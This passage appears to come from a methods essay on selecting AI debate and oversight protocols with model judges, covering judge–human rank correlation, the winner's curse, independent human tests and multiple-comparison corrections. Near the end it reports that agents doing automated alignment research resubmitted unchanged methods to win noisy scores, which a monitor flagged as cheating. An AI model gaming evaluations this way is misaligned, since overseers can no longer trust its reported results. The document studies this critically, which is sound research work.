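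Claude's average stayed flat, but judges with the true belief went from 91.4% to 93.4% and judges with the false belief went from 13.1% to 8.1%. The model's instructions were to speak from its assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how the model handled those conflicting instructions. Unlike a person who has never heard of mirror-image molecules, the model had information about them and was told to doubt them.

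### Six protocols in nearly the same order

Carro and colleagues also tried several ways of combining judges, so we can compare how a small set of protocols ranks with people as judges and with Claude Sonnet 4. In one version of debate, the final question was about a related statement instead of the one debated. In deliberation, judges discussed the debate in a small group and then answered individually. Voting took the majority answer of three judges, and weighted voting gave confident judges more weight. The table shows final accuracy in per cent, with Claude given the belief instructions.

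| Protocol | People | Claude Sonnet 4 | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 48.8 | 48.0 | One judge |
| Debate, same statement | 57.6 | 50.8 | One judge |
| Debate, related statement | 58.4 | 51.0 | One judge |
| Debate and deliberation | 62.2 | 50.0 | One judge, after discussion |
| Debate and voting | 62.5 | 53.8 | Group of three |
| Debate and weighted voting | 65.3 | 55.3 | Group of three |

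Both columns have weighted voting first, voting second and consultancy last. The rankings differ most on deliberation, which is third for people and fifth for Claude. The paper doesn't report a correlation between the two rankings, but these six pairs of figures give a Spearman's rank correlation of about 0.83.

The two rankings can be similar even though debate helps people and doesn't help Claude, because a ranking depends only on the order of the protocols' scores, not on how accuracy changed from before the debate to after it. Claude's accuracy fell slightly in both debate and consultancy but ended lower in consultancy, so debate still ranks higher. Adding a constant to every score in a column, or halving all the gaps between them, would leave the rank correlation at 0.83. The human scores span 16.5 points and Claude's span 7.3, partly because of the design. Half of the Claude judges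 began with a false belief and most of them kept it, so their average stayed close to 50% under every protocol.

The 0.83 is weak evidence for a high ρ. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match at least this well about 3% of the time (21 of the 720 possible orderings of six protocols). But that figure wrongly treats the six results as independent. For voting, the researchers reused human data from other experiments, sorting people who had judged the same debate into groups of three and counting their votes. Weighted voting used the same groups.

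Voting also helps because a majority can be right when one judge is wrong, which has little to do with how a judge responds to debate. Three independent judges who are each right 57.6% of the time reach a correct majority 61.3% of the time. Without the two voting protocols, the rank correlation across the other four protocols drops to 0.4.

Noise could also have produced much of the order. Each human percentage has a standard error of roughly four to six points, while debate on the same statement and debate on a related one are 0.8 points apart, and deliberation and voting are 0.3 points apart. A repeat of the experiment could easily reverse either pair. The protocols, which range from a single adviser to a vote among three judges, also differ more fundamentally than most variants in a screening stage would. Agreement about these six is therefore weak evidence about whether people and Claude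 would agree on two prompts for the same debate.

### Equal accuracy doesn't mean equal rankings

A team might choose a model judge because its average accuracy matches that of people. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found such a match in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to decide whether claims about the disease were true. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim. People were right 70.1% of the time over 448 debates. As judges, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, 70.7%.

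The researchers also gave GPT-4o judges personas that copied the participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were more accurate than the people they imitated. The judges' accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when they didn't.

Two judges can have the same average score and still rank variants differently. Suppose a model judge scores 66%, 68%, 72% and 74% on four variants, and people score 74%, 72%, 68% and 66% on the same four. Both average 70%, but the variant on which the model judge scores highest is the one on which people score lowest. Matching averages show that the constant offset between the judges is small, but that offset doesn't affect which variant is chosen.

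Agreement on individual claims is more informative. Rahman and colleagues ran the model judges on the debates that people had judged, and the default judge gave the same verdict as the person 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are each right about 70% of the time would agree about 58% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, because they would often both be right. The observed agreement is about ten points higher than that, but far below the roughly 100% expected if both made the same mistakes.

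In debate, personas made the model judges more accurate but did not make them agree with people more often. With personas, the judges matched people's verdicts in 66.1% of debates, slightly less often than without them, even though their higher accuracy raised the agreement expected from accuracy alone to about 61%. In consultancy, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

Agreement on single claims is a different measure from ρ. Two judges can disagree on many questions and still rank the variants identically if their disagreements are spread evenly across variants, or agree on most questions and rank the variants differently if their few disagreements are concentrated in one or two variants. Rahman and colleagues compared only two protocols, debate and consultancy, and every type of judge did better with debate. Two protocols can be ranked in only two ways, so this agreement is encouraging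 but weak evidence.

### How well model judges rank whole systems

A few studies outside oversight research have measured agreement on rankings directly. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better one. Five model judges compared the same pairs of answers, and Han and Kim used the verdicts to rank the nine systems.

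They had registered a prediction in advance that judges would often disagree with people on single comparisons but still rank the systems much as people did. The prediction was right about single comparisons but wrong about rankings. The nine systems form 36 pairs. The two best judges put 34 of these pairs in the same order as people, two others 30, and the worst 21, when coin flips would average 18. The corresponding Spearman correlations range from 0.97 to 0.22. Using these two extremes as ρ in the running example would give expected human leads of about 2.5 and 0.6 points from the same amount of screening.

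The two judges whose rankings agreed most closely with people's were cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two larger Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed less closely. Han and Kim note that this doesn't make the larger models' verdicts worse, because the comparison is with users' preferences and there is no correct answer. But a team that wants to predict people's preferences can't assume that a more capable judge will do better.

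They also tested whether more verdicts would help. Users' votes clearly favoured one system in 23 of the pairs. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the users' favourite in 22 of them. Opus failed to do so in 8 pairs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in 16, even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts per pair). In some of those pairs, the judge's verdicts favoured the other system, and more verdicts cannot correct that, so the ceiling from the earlier table also appears in real data.

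Checking one model judge against another was only a partial safeguard. Haiku and Luna reached the same significant conclusion on 8 of the 23 pairs, and 7 of those conclusions matched the users' votes. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so the second judge added nothing. A team without human data wouldn't know whether its second judge was redundant in this way.

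*LLMEval-Fair* (2025) is more favourable. It found close agreement between a model judge and human experts on individual scores. It also had three model judges from different companies score the same 1,300 answers, and they ranked the systems that wrote them similarly, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.847. Those correlations only compare models with each other, and models can share preferences that people lack.

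Rankings of whole AI systems may also overstate how well a model judge agrees with people, because the systems often differ a great deal. Suppose the quality that both people and the model judge respond to varies across systems with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each kind of judge adds its own biases with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The judge correlation is then 0.98. If the same judges compare variants of one protocol, and the shared quality varies by only 1.4 points, the correlation falls to 0.5. The model judge is as biased as before, but the differences it has to detect are now no larger than its biases. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search engines, calls it an open question whether model judges can reliably distinguish between strong systems or between small variations of one system, and protocol screening consists largely of such comparisons.

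Studies of debate are less reassuring. Khan and colleagues found that people and model judges both did better with debate than with consultancy but ranked the debaters differently.

### Estimating the judge correlation

A team could estimate ρ by testing a set of variants on both kinds of judge and correlating the two sets of scores. The raw correlation will be too low, because noise in either set weakens it:

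expected observed correlation = ρ × √(R × R_H)

Here R_H is the reliability of the human scores. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root gives a corrected estimate of ρ.

The correction works poorly in a small study. Suppose the team in the running example collects 100 human judgements on each of its 20 variants, or 2,000 in total. R_H is still only 0.18, so if ρ is 0.5, the observed correlation should be about 0.14. It should be about 0.28 if people agree perfectly with the model judge, and zero if their judgements are unrelated to the model's. With 20 variants, the standard error is about 0.23, so one study of this size can't distinguish between these cases.

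Technology companies deal with this by pooling old experiments. Tripuraneni and colleagues used 307 past tests of changes to a recommendation system, each with measurements of the proxies and the long-term outcome. They modeled each measured effect as a true effect plus noise of known size, and assumed that the true effects in all the experiments come from one distribution. Fitting this model estimates how strongly the true effects on the proxies and the long-term outcome are correlated, even though nobody observes those effects directly.

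The model also allows for errors that the two measurements share, which would arise in oversight experiments whenever people and the model judge read the same transcripts. If the honest debater happened to argue badly in a run, both scores would fall, and the judges would look more alike than they are.

A company with such an estimate can convert a short-run result into a long-run prediction. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, called an autosurrogate, which uses the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on that metric. In the running example, an apparent lead of 5.5 points predicts a human lead of 1.3, so the conversion factor is 0.23.

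Oversight researchers would need a shared record of variants tested on both kinds of judge, but the debate studies discussed here each compare only a handful of protocols. The record would have to include some variants that did badly in screening, because finalists all have high screening scores and a correlation among them alone would usually understate ρ. Tripuraneni and colleagues also call their assumption of a common distribution strong. It would be harder to defend in oversight research, where debaters and judges change every few months and some variants come from agents that tuned them to a particular judge.

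Until such a record exists, a team can calculate the winner's expected human lead for a range of ρ values. In the running example, if ρ is between 0.2 and 0.8, that lead is 0.5 to 2.0 points.

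## Confirming the winner on fresh questions and human judges

In the running example, the winner scored 5.5 points above average with the model judge and should be about 1.3 points above average with people. The second figure depends on an assumed correlation between model and human judges, so the team still has to measure the winner's accuracy with people. That measurement will be unbiased if the human test is independent of the screening, no matter how many variants the team screened.

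### Why an independent human test is unbiased

Suppose a team picks the winning protocol, W, from model-judge scores alone, then tests it on new questions, with new debates and human judges who had no part in the project. Let H be W's true accuracy with human judges and Ĥ its measured accuracy in this test.

1. Fix the screening results. They determine which variant is W, so H is now an ordinary fixed number.
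2. The human data are independent of the screening results, so fixing those results doesn't change how the human data behave. The test works exactly as it would if someone had named the variant before the project began.
3. For a variant that someone names in advance, the measured accuracy is right on average. The average of Ĥ is therefore H.
4. Steps 1 to 3 hold for every possible set of screening results, so Ĥ is also right on average over all of them.

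The argument doesn't depend on the number of variants, so the estimate is as unbiased after screening 20,000 variants as after screening two. For the same reason, a 95% confidence interval from the human test has its usual coverage, and a significance test of the winner needs no correction for the variants the team dropped.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about machine learning. Researchers fit a predictor on one set of data and measure its accuracy on another, the holdout set. The measurement is valid because the predictor doesn't depend on the holdout data. Berman and colleagues list this approach, sample splitting, among the known remedies for the winner's curse.

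The proof doesn't require a good model judge. If ρ is 0, the winner will be no better than average with people, and on average the human test will show this. The proof covers only one winner. A team that tests several finalists on people and reports the best human score reintroduces the winner's curse at the human stage.

### How a human test loses its independence

Step 2 fails if something that helped the winner in the screening turns up again in the human test.

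In the running example, luck added 3.0 points to the winner's score, partly because its set of questions was easy. If a third of the error variance comes from the questions, as with the judge who guesses at half of them, then so does about 1.0 of the 3.0 points. Questions are easy to reuse, but if people also find this set easy, reusing it in the human test raises the winner's human score by about a point, nearly as much as the gain the team is looking for.

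Running a baseline protocol on the same questions cancels the part of this bias that comes from questions being easy under every protocol, but not the part that comes from questions that suit the winner. For instance, the winner's prompt might tell debaters to quote numbers, and unusually many of the stories might depend on fuel gauge readings and dates.

Reusing transcripts is more tempting, because the team already has 400 debates from the winner and would only have to pay people to read them. The winner scored 80.5%, or 322 right out of 400, but its expected true accuracy with the model judge is 77.5%, or 310, so about 12 of the correct verdicts were luck. Some were lucky guesses by the model judge, which won't affect human judges. Others came from debates in which the honest debater happened to argue well. In the story about the ship, the debater might find the engineer's line about the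 gauge in only one run out of three. If it found the line in the screening run, people who read that transcript will probably choose the fuel too. If 8 of the 12 lucky verdicts came from debates like this, and those debates also persuade people, the human score will be 2 points too high.

The proof shows that, with the transcripts held fixed, a test on reused transcripts gives an unbiased estimate of how often people reach the right answer from those 400 transcripts. The test also measures how often people and the model judge agree when they read the same debates. But it doesn't estimate how well the protocol will do the next time someone runs it, and having more people read the same transcripts doesn't help with that. Consultancy transcripts have a further problem, because readers see answers to the model judge's questions and can't ask their own.

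Human pilot data can also bias the final estimate. Suppose a team collects 50 human judgements on each of its top four variants and picks the one with the best pilot score. If all four are equally good and people are right 75% of the time, the best pilot score will be about 6.3 percentage points too high on average. If the team then collects 350 more judgements on that variant and pools all 400, the estimate will still be about 0.8 points too high on average. Using only the 350 new judgements removes this bias. A pilot is still a good way to choose a finalist or fix confusing instructions, as long as the final estimate excludes the pilot data.

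Reusing judges can also inflate the estimate. Suppose five colleagues read early debates and complained that the arguments were too long, so the team cut the word limit until they were satisfied. The protocol now suits those five, who have also had practice with it. If they make up a fifth of the judges in the final test and are 10 points more accurate with the winning protocol than newcomers would be, the estimate is 2 points too high. The team can avoid this by recruiting only new judges for the final test. Carro and colleagues went further and gave each person only one debate to judge, so that nothing a judge learned from one debate could affect the next.

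### Returning to the same held-out set

A team can also gradually bias a human test that started out clean. Suppose the winner does worse than hoped, so the team rewrites the prompt and tests it again on the held-out questions. After five versions with 400 human judgements each, it reports the best score. If the versions are equally good, that score is about 2.5 points too high on average. New questions in every round wouldn't remove this bias, because it comes from reporting the best of five results. The team would need to test the chosen version once more.

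Dwork and colleagues simulated a more extreme case. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set. The analyst had used the same holdout set to check each attribute, which looks like good practice, and to measure the final accuracy.

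Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy, and Thresholdout compares its averages on the training and holdout sets. If the averages are close, it reports only that. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. The analyst learns so little about the holdout set that it is hard to overfit to it. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of checks that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this cap as a limitation and proposes an alternative.

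Thresholdout is of little use for a test on people. In ordinary machine learning, researchers can collect the holdout labels once and reuse them to score every new predictor. In an oversight experiment, each new variant needs new debates and new human verdicts, even on old questions. Thresholdout is also too coarse, because its reported accuracy in the simulation could differ from the holdout accuracy by up to 4 points, about three times the expected human gain in the running example. Taken literally, the paper's theorem would require about seven million holdout examples to answer 20 queries to within 4 points with 95% confidence, although Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend the values in their proof for direct use. Something like Thresholdout makes more sense at the screening stage, where an agent may query a model judge thousands of times.

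The same paper contains a simpler result that a small team can use. If everything the team learned from earlier tests on a held-out set fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories, so the chance that the next test misleads the team is at most 2^k times what it would be on fresh data. For example, a team that has learned only "pass" or "fail" from three earlier tests has eight possible histories, so an error rate of 1% can rise to at most 8%. The bound soon becomes useless if the team studies every score and transcript, because it then learns far more than three bits.

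### Held-out results from automated alignment research

In two projects from 2026, language-model agents tried many ways of training a model and kept the best, much as a team screens protocols. Both projects report the score from the search and results on material outside it. Neither involved debate or human judges.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. On a dataset of chat preferences, the copies reached 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning existing methods.

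The agents could submit results for scoring without limit, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next generation.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results on two new datasets, where the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results on coding worse. The fall from 0.97 to 0.47 doesn't measure the winner's curse, because the tasks differ and the method may suit coding less well. The new figures may also be a little too high, since Wen and colleagues allowed some tuning of the methods' settings on the new datasets.

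Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78 in the search.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, separated the stages more carefully. Their agents looked for training methods that reduce a fault such as deception, and saw each method's scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers then chose among the leading methods using a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Finally, they ran the chosen method through Petri, a tool that audits a model's behaviour in simulated conversations. They did not use the Petri results to select anything, so those results serve as a confirmation test. The researchers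 also note that the best search score is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150.

For two faults, they audited methods from several levels of the ranking. The table gives Petri scores from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Prompt injection is a fault in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes.

| Fault | Untrained model | Method near the middle of the ranking | Winner |
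|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The winner scored higher in the search but did little or no better in the audit. A team should expect this if much of a top-ranked method's lead comes from luck or a close fit to the benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues point out that such small models may have had little room left to improve, and they audited only four methods per fault.

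They also ran a search on a single prompt-injection benchmark, where the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. It did much worse on two prompt-injection benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen, closing 2.0% of the gap on one and widening it by 11.9% on the other. The researchers retrained the method before measuring it, so a lucky training run can't explain the difference. The method had probably overfitted to the first benchmark. New questions from that benchmark wouldn't have revealed this, so a team that screens protocols on one dataset should draw at least some of its confirmation questions from another.

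Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a high score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

### How many human judgements the test needs

The winner's curse doesn't bias an independent human test, but it can ruin the planning for one. Suppose a team compares the winner with a baseline protocol and collects n judgements on each. If their true accuracies with people are p₂ and p₁, the measured difference has a standard error of √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n). In a two-sided 5% test, the difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. To have an 80% chance of reaching that point (80% power), the true gain must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80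 in total. Solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The gain is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed. The table assumes that people are right 75% of the time with the baseline. Its last column shows the power of a test with 890 judgements per protocol.

| True gain in points | What the figure is in the running example | Judgements per protocol for 80% power | Power with 890 |
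|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Winner's apparent lead in the screening | 890 | 80% |
| 2.5 | Expected true lead with the model judge | 4,500 | 24% |
| 1.3 | Expected lead with people | 17,000 | 9% |

A team that assumes the screening lead is the true gain will plan for 890 judgements per protocol. If the true gain is 1.3 points, the test will miss it about nine times in ten. When such a test finds a significant gain, the measured gain is at least 4 points, which is three times the true gain. The human estimate is unbiased across all tests, but it is biased upward across the significant ones.

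A null result therefore doesn't show that the winner is useless. If the test measures a gain of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 5, which includes a slightly harmful effect, the 1.3 points the team should have expected, and a gain almost as large as the screening lead. Carro and colleagues' comparison of debate and consultancy, with 92 and 80 participants, was smaller still, and had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap was about 21 points.

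Few teams can collect 34,000 human judgements. Using the same new questions for both protocols reduces the number needed, as it does in screening. If a third of the variance comes from the questions' difficulty, the number falls from 17,000 to about 11,400 judgements per protocol. A team could instead look for larger differences, since detecting a 10-point gain takes only about 250 judgements per protocol. Human testing is therefore much more practical for radically different protocols than for two wordings of a prompt. A test with 890 judgements can still show whether the winner is much worse than the baseline.

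### Why ten verdicts on one question count for less

The sample sizes above are for independent judgements, with a different question and a different person each time, but teams often have several people judge each question. Their verdicts tend to agree, because most people find the same questions hard and a good argument persuades many of them.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in verdicts that comes from differences between questions, including the debates about them. Let m be the number of people who judge each question (it has nothing to do with m(K), the expected maximum). If a single verdict has a variance of 1, averaging m verdicts on the same question leaves the question's share unchanged and divides the rest by m. The variance of the average is therefore ICC + (1 − ICC)/m. With independent verdicts, it would be 1/m. The first divided by the second is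 the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgements. The table shows this number for 400 judgements if the ICC is one third.

| Questions | People per question | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 |
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 200 |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 100 |

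More people can't make up for a shortage of questions. With 100 questions, even an unlimited number of people would give the equivalent of only 300 independent judgements, because adding people doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. To match 890 independent judgements per protocol with four people per question, a team needs 1,780 judgements on 445 questions. Extra people per question make sense mainly when questions are scarce or expensive to write. The team can then generate a new debate for each person, so that people judging the same question don't all read the same arguments.

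Ignoring the clustering makes a result look too certain. With 40 questions and ten people per question, the true standard error is twice what a simple calculation gives. If the two protocols also use different questions, a nominal 5% test will give a false positive about a third of the time. When both protocols use the same questions, the shared difficulty cancels, and the relevant ICC reflects how much the difference between the protocols varies from question to question. It is usually smaller, but it isn't zero if some questions suit one protocol better.

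The same formula applies to people who judge many debates, with m as the number of debates per person. In Rahman and colleagues' study, 68 people judged 448 debates, about 6.6 each. If differences between people accounted for 5% of the variance, the design effect would be about 1.3. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person one debate, but the 92 people who judged debates covered only ten topics, about nine people per topic. If topics accounted for 5% of the variance, the design effect would be about 1.4. Adding topics would reduce it, but adding people to the same ten topics would not.

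## Multiple comparisons and the number of finalists

A human test with one finalist, one baseline and one measure of accuracy involves a single comparison. If the two protocols are equally good, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. But human studies are expensive, so teams usually make more comparisons in each one. They may test several finalists, record judges' confidence as well as their accuracy, or check whether experts do better than crowd workers. Each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive, and each extra finalist leaves fewer judgements for the others.

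### Which comparisons need correction

If no finalist differs from the baseline, each test has a 0.95 chance of avoiding a false positive. Five independent tests all avoid one with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.77, so the chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is 23%. The rate is about 18% if all five finalists are compared with one baseline group the same size as each finalist's group. The tests are then no longer independent, because a baseline group that does badly by luck makes all five finalists look good at once.

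Variants that the team dropped before testing on humans don't count towards the number of comparisons, because the human data are independent of the screening.

Geneticists follow a similar rule when they discard some genes before testing the rest. Hackstadt and Hess (2009), in *Filtering for increased power for microarray data analysis*, explain that this leaves fewer tests to correct for, which makes real differences easier to detect. But van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, show that the correction is biased if the filter removes genes with no real effect unevenly across the range of p-values. Screening on model-judge scores from separate debates can't cause this problem.

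Choosing finalists by their human results can inflate the family-wise error rate, even after a correction for the number of finalists. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good variants on people, keeps the five with the smallest p-values and corrects for five tests by requiring p < 0.01. All 20 variants had a chance to reach that threshold, so if the tests are independent, the family-wise error rate is 18% instead of 5%.

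Everything the team examines in the human data counts toward the number of comparisons, including outcomes, subgroups and pools of judges. Measuring one finalist on accuracy and confidence, with both crowd workers and graduate students, takes four tests. Four independent tests give at least one false positive 19% of the time (Wason, Stecher and Mander, 2014, *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials*). Tests that the team ran but left out of its paper also count.

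A significance test on the screening scores needs to correct for all K variants. In the running example, the winner's apparent lead of 5.5 points over the average variant is about 2.5 standard errors, which would give a p-value of about 0.01 for a variant named in advance. But 20 identical variants would produce a lead at least this large about one time in ten. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 gives 0.0025, which requires a lead of about 6.5 points. Even a lead that large shows only that the variant is better with the model judge.

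### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is 0.01 or less. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the family-wise error rate is at most 5 × 1% = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

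Holm's method gives the same guarantee but finds more of the real differences. The p-values in this table are made up, and each one comes from comparing a finalist with the baseline.

| Finalist | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.044 |
| C | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.048 |
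| D | 0.030 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.060 |
| E | 0.210 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.210 |

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/5, or 0.01. A passes.
3. Four tests remain, so compare the next with 0.05/4, or 0.0125. B passes.
4. Compare the next with 0.05/3, or 0.0167. C passes.
5. Compare the next with 0.05/2, or 0.025. D fails, so stop. D and E are not significant.

A to D would all be significant without correction, but only A remains significant after a Bonferroni correction. Each adjusted p-value in the last column is the original multiplied by the number of tests remaining at that step. If the result is lower than the adjusted value in the row above, it is raised to match, and any result above 1 is set to 1. The adjusted values can all be compared with 0.05.

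Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even though its threshold loosens as finalists pass. Suppose three of the five finalists are really no better or worse than the baseline. Before the method wrongly passes one of them, it can have passed only the two that do differ, so at least three tests remain and the threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three has a p-value below that is at most 3 × 0.05/3, or 5%.

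### Several finalists against one baseline

Dunnett's test compares several groups with a shared baseline. It uses the known correlation between the tests, which is 0.5 when the groups are the same size, whereas Bonferroni and Holm have to allow for any relationship between them. With five finalists in a large study, a difference has to be at least 2.51 standard errors from zero to be significant under Dunnett's test, compared with 2.58 under Bonferroni and 1.96 with no correction. Bonferroni would therefore need only about 5% more judgements to detect the same observed difference.

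Statisticians disagree about whether such comparisons always need correction. Wason and colleagues summarise Hughes's argument that nobody would correct for several treatments tested in separate trials, so sharing a control group shouldn't change that. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, agree that distinct treatments should not require correction. Rothman objects to corrections in general, because they make real effects harder to find.

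There is more agreement on correcting for multiple comparisons when a trial tests several doses or schedules of one drug. Any success would lead doctors to recommend the same drug, so each dose gives it another chance to succeed by luck. Wason and colleagues reviewed 59 trials published in 2012 and found that 67% of confirmatory trials with several doses made a correction, compared with 30% of those with separate treatments.

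Testing five prompts for the same debate protocol is like testing five doses of one drug. If one of them beats the baseline, the team will probably report that debate works, so it should correct for all five comparisons. A study of debate, consultancy and a vote among judges is closer to a trial of separate drugs, so the case for correction is weaker. The case is stronger if the team plans to headline whichever protocol does best.

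### When the false discovery rate is more suitable

The false discovery rate is the expected share of claimed differences that are false, counted as zero if there are no claims. It is usually controlled with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which compares the smallest of five p-values with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05, then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit. That result and every result with a smaller p-value count as discoveries. In the table above, D's p-value of 0.030 is within its limit of 0.04, so A to D all pass.

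This more lenient standard suits a screening stage in which several dozen variants may advance to another round with model judges. A false positive there wastes some computing time, whereas a good variant that the team drops is gone. If 40 variants pass at a false discovery rate of 5%, around two of them may be no better than the baseline, and the next round can find that out. (A team that has already decided to advance its top five needs no significance test at all.)

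*Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* argues for controlling the false discovery rate in trials with several treatments as well. For a human test with two or three finalists, controlling the family-wise error rate seems better, because one false positive could be the study's entire finding.

### An 11-point gain that was not significant

Carro and colleagues applied Holm's method both within and across the protocols they tested on people. In their group deliberation experiment, accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, with an adjusted p-value of 0.118.

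The percentages imply 127 judges, of whom 21 switched to the right statement and 7 switched away from it. If both kinds of switch were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time. The published p-value is higher mainly because of the Holm correction, although the researchers also accounted for people sharing discussion rooms. The gain in their main debate experiment did remain significant after correction (p = 0.028).

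The 11-point gain came from reading the debate, before the group discussed anything, and the discussion left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2%. These results don't show that debate worked in one experiment and failed in the other. In a third experiment, each person also began by reading a debate alone, then deliberated with two language models. All three groups had done the same task up to the end of the reading.

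Together they include 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight people switched to the correct statement and 25 switched away from it. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand studies. This pooling was done after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. But planning one combined test of reading a debate would have given the researchers more data and fewer comparisons to correct for.

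The effect of correcting for extra comparisons is even clearer in the subgroups. Among the 45 people in the main debate experiment who began with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy rose by 24.4 percentage points. Thirteen switched to the right statement and two switched away from it, which gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.007. The corrected p-value was 0.163. No subgroup's change in accuracy was statistically significant after correction in any of the protocols, and Carro and colleagues say readers should treat the pattern as descriptive.

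A team that cares most about one comparison can test it at the full 5% by fixing the order of tests before collecting data. It tests the second comparison, also at 5%, only if the first is significant, and stops at the first result that isn't. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. Hierarchical methods like this one, together with related methods, were the most common correction in Wason and colleagues' review. The winner's accuracy against the baseline could come first, followed by confidence and then results for experts. But if the first test isn't significant, the team can't claim significance for any later one, however small its p-value.

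### One finalist or five?

A team with 960 human judgements could give 480 to one finalist and 480 to the baseline. At 75% accuracy, the measured difference would have a standard error of 2.8 points. With five finalists and the baseline, each protocol would get only 160 judgements, and the standard error of each finalist's difference from the baseline would rise to 4.8 points.

But the variant that the model judge scores highest may not be the best one for people. In the running example, where ρ is 0.5, it is the best of the 20 for people only about 14% of the time. The best variant for people is in the model judge's top five about half the time, so testing more finalists with people gives a better chance of correcting the model judge's choice.

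This table shows both effects. The last column gives the chosen finalist's expected true lead over the average variant, assuming the team chooses the finalist with the highest human score. All columns except the first two are in percentage points.

| Finalists | Judgements per protocol | Standard error of a difference | Smallest significant difference (Dunnett) | Expected human lead of the chosen finalist |
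|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 320 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 240 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 160 | 4.8 | 12.2 | 1.9 |

Two or three finalists provide nearly all the improvement in the choice of protocol. Adding more brings in variants that the model judge rated lower and makes the human scores noisier. With ten finalists, the expected lead falls back to about 1.7 points. If people and the model judge ranked the variants identically, one finalist would give an expected lead of 2.5 points, and five would give about 2.4.

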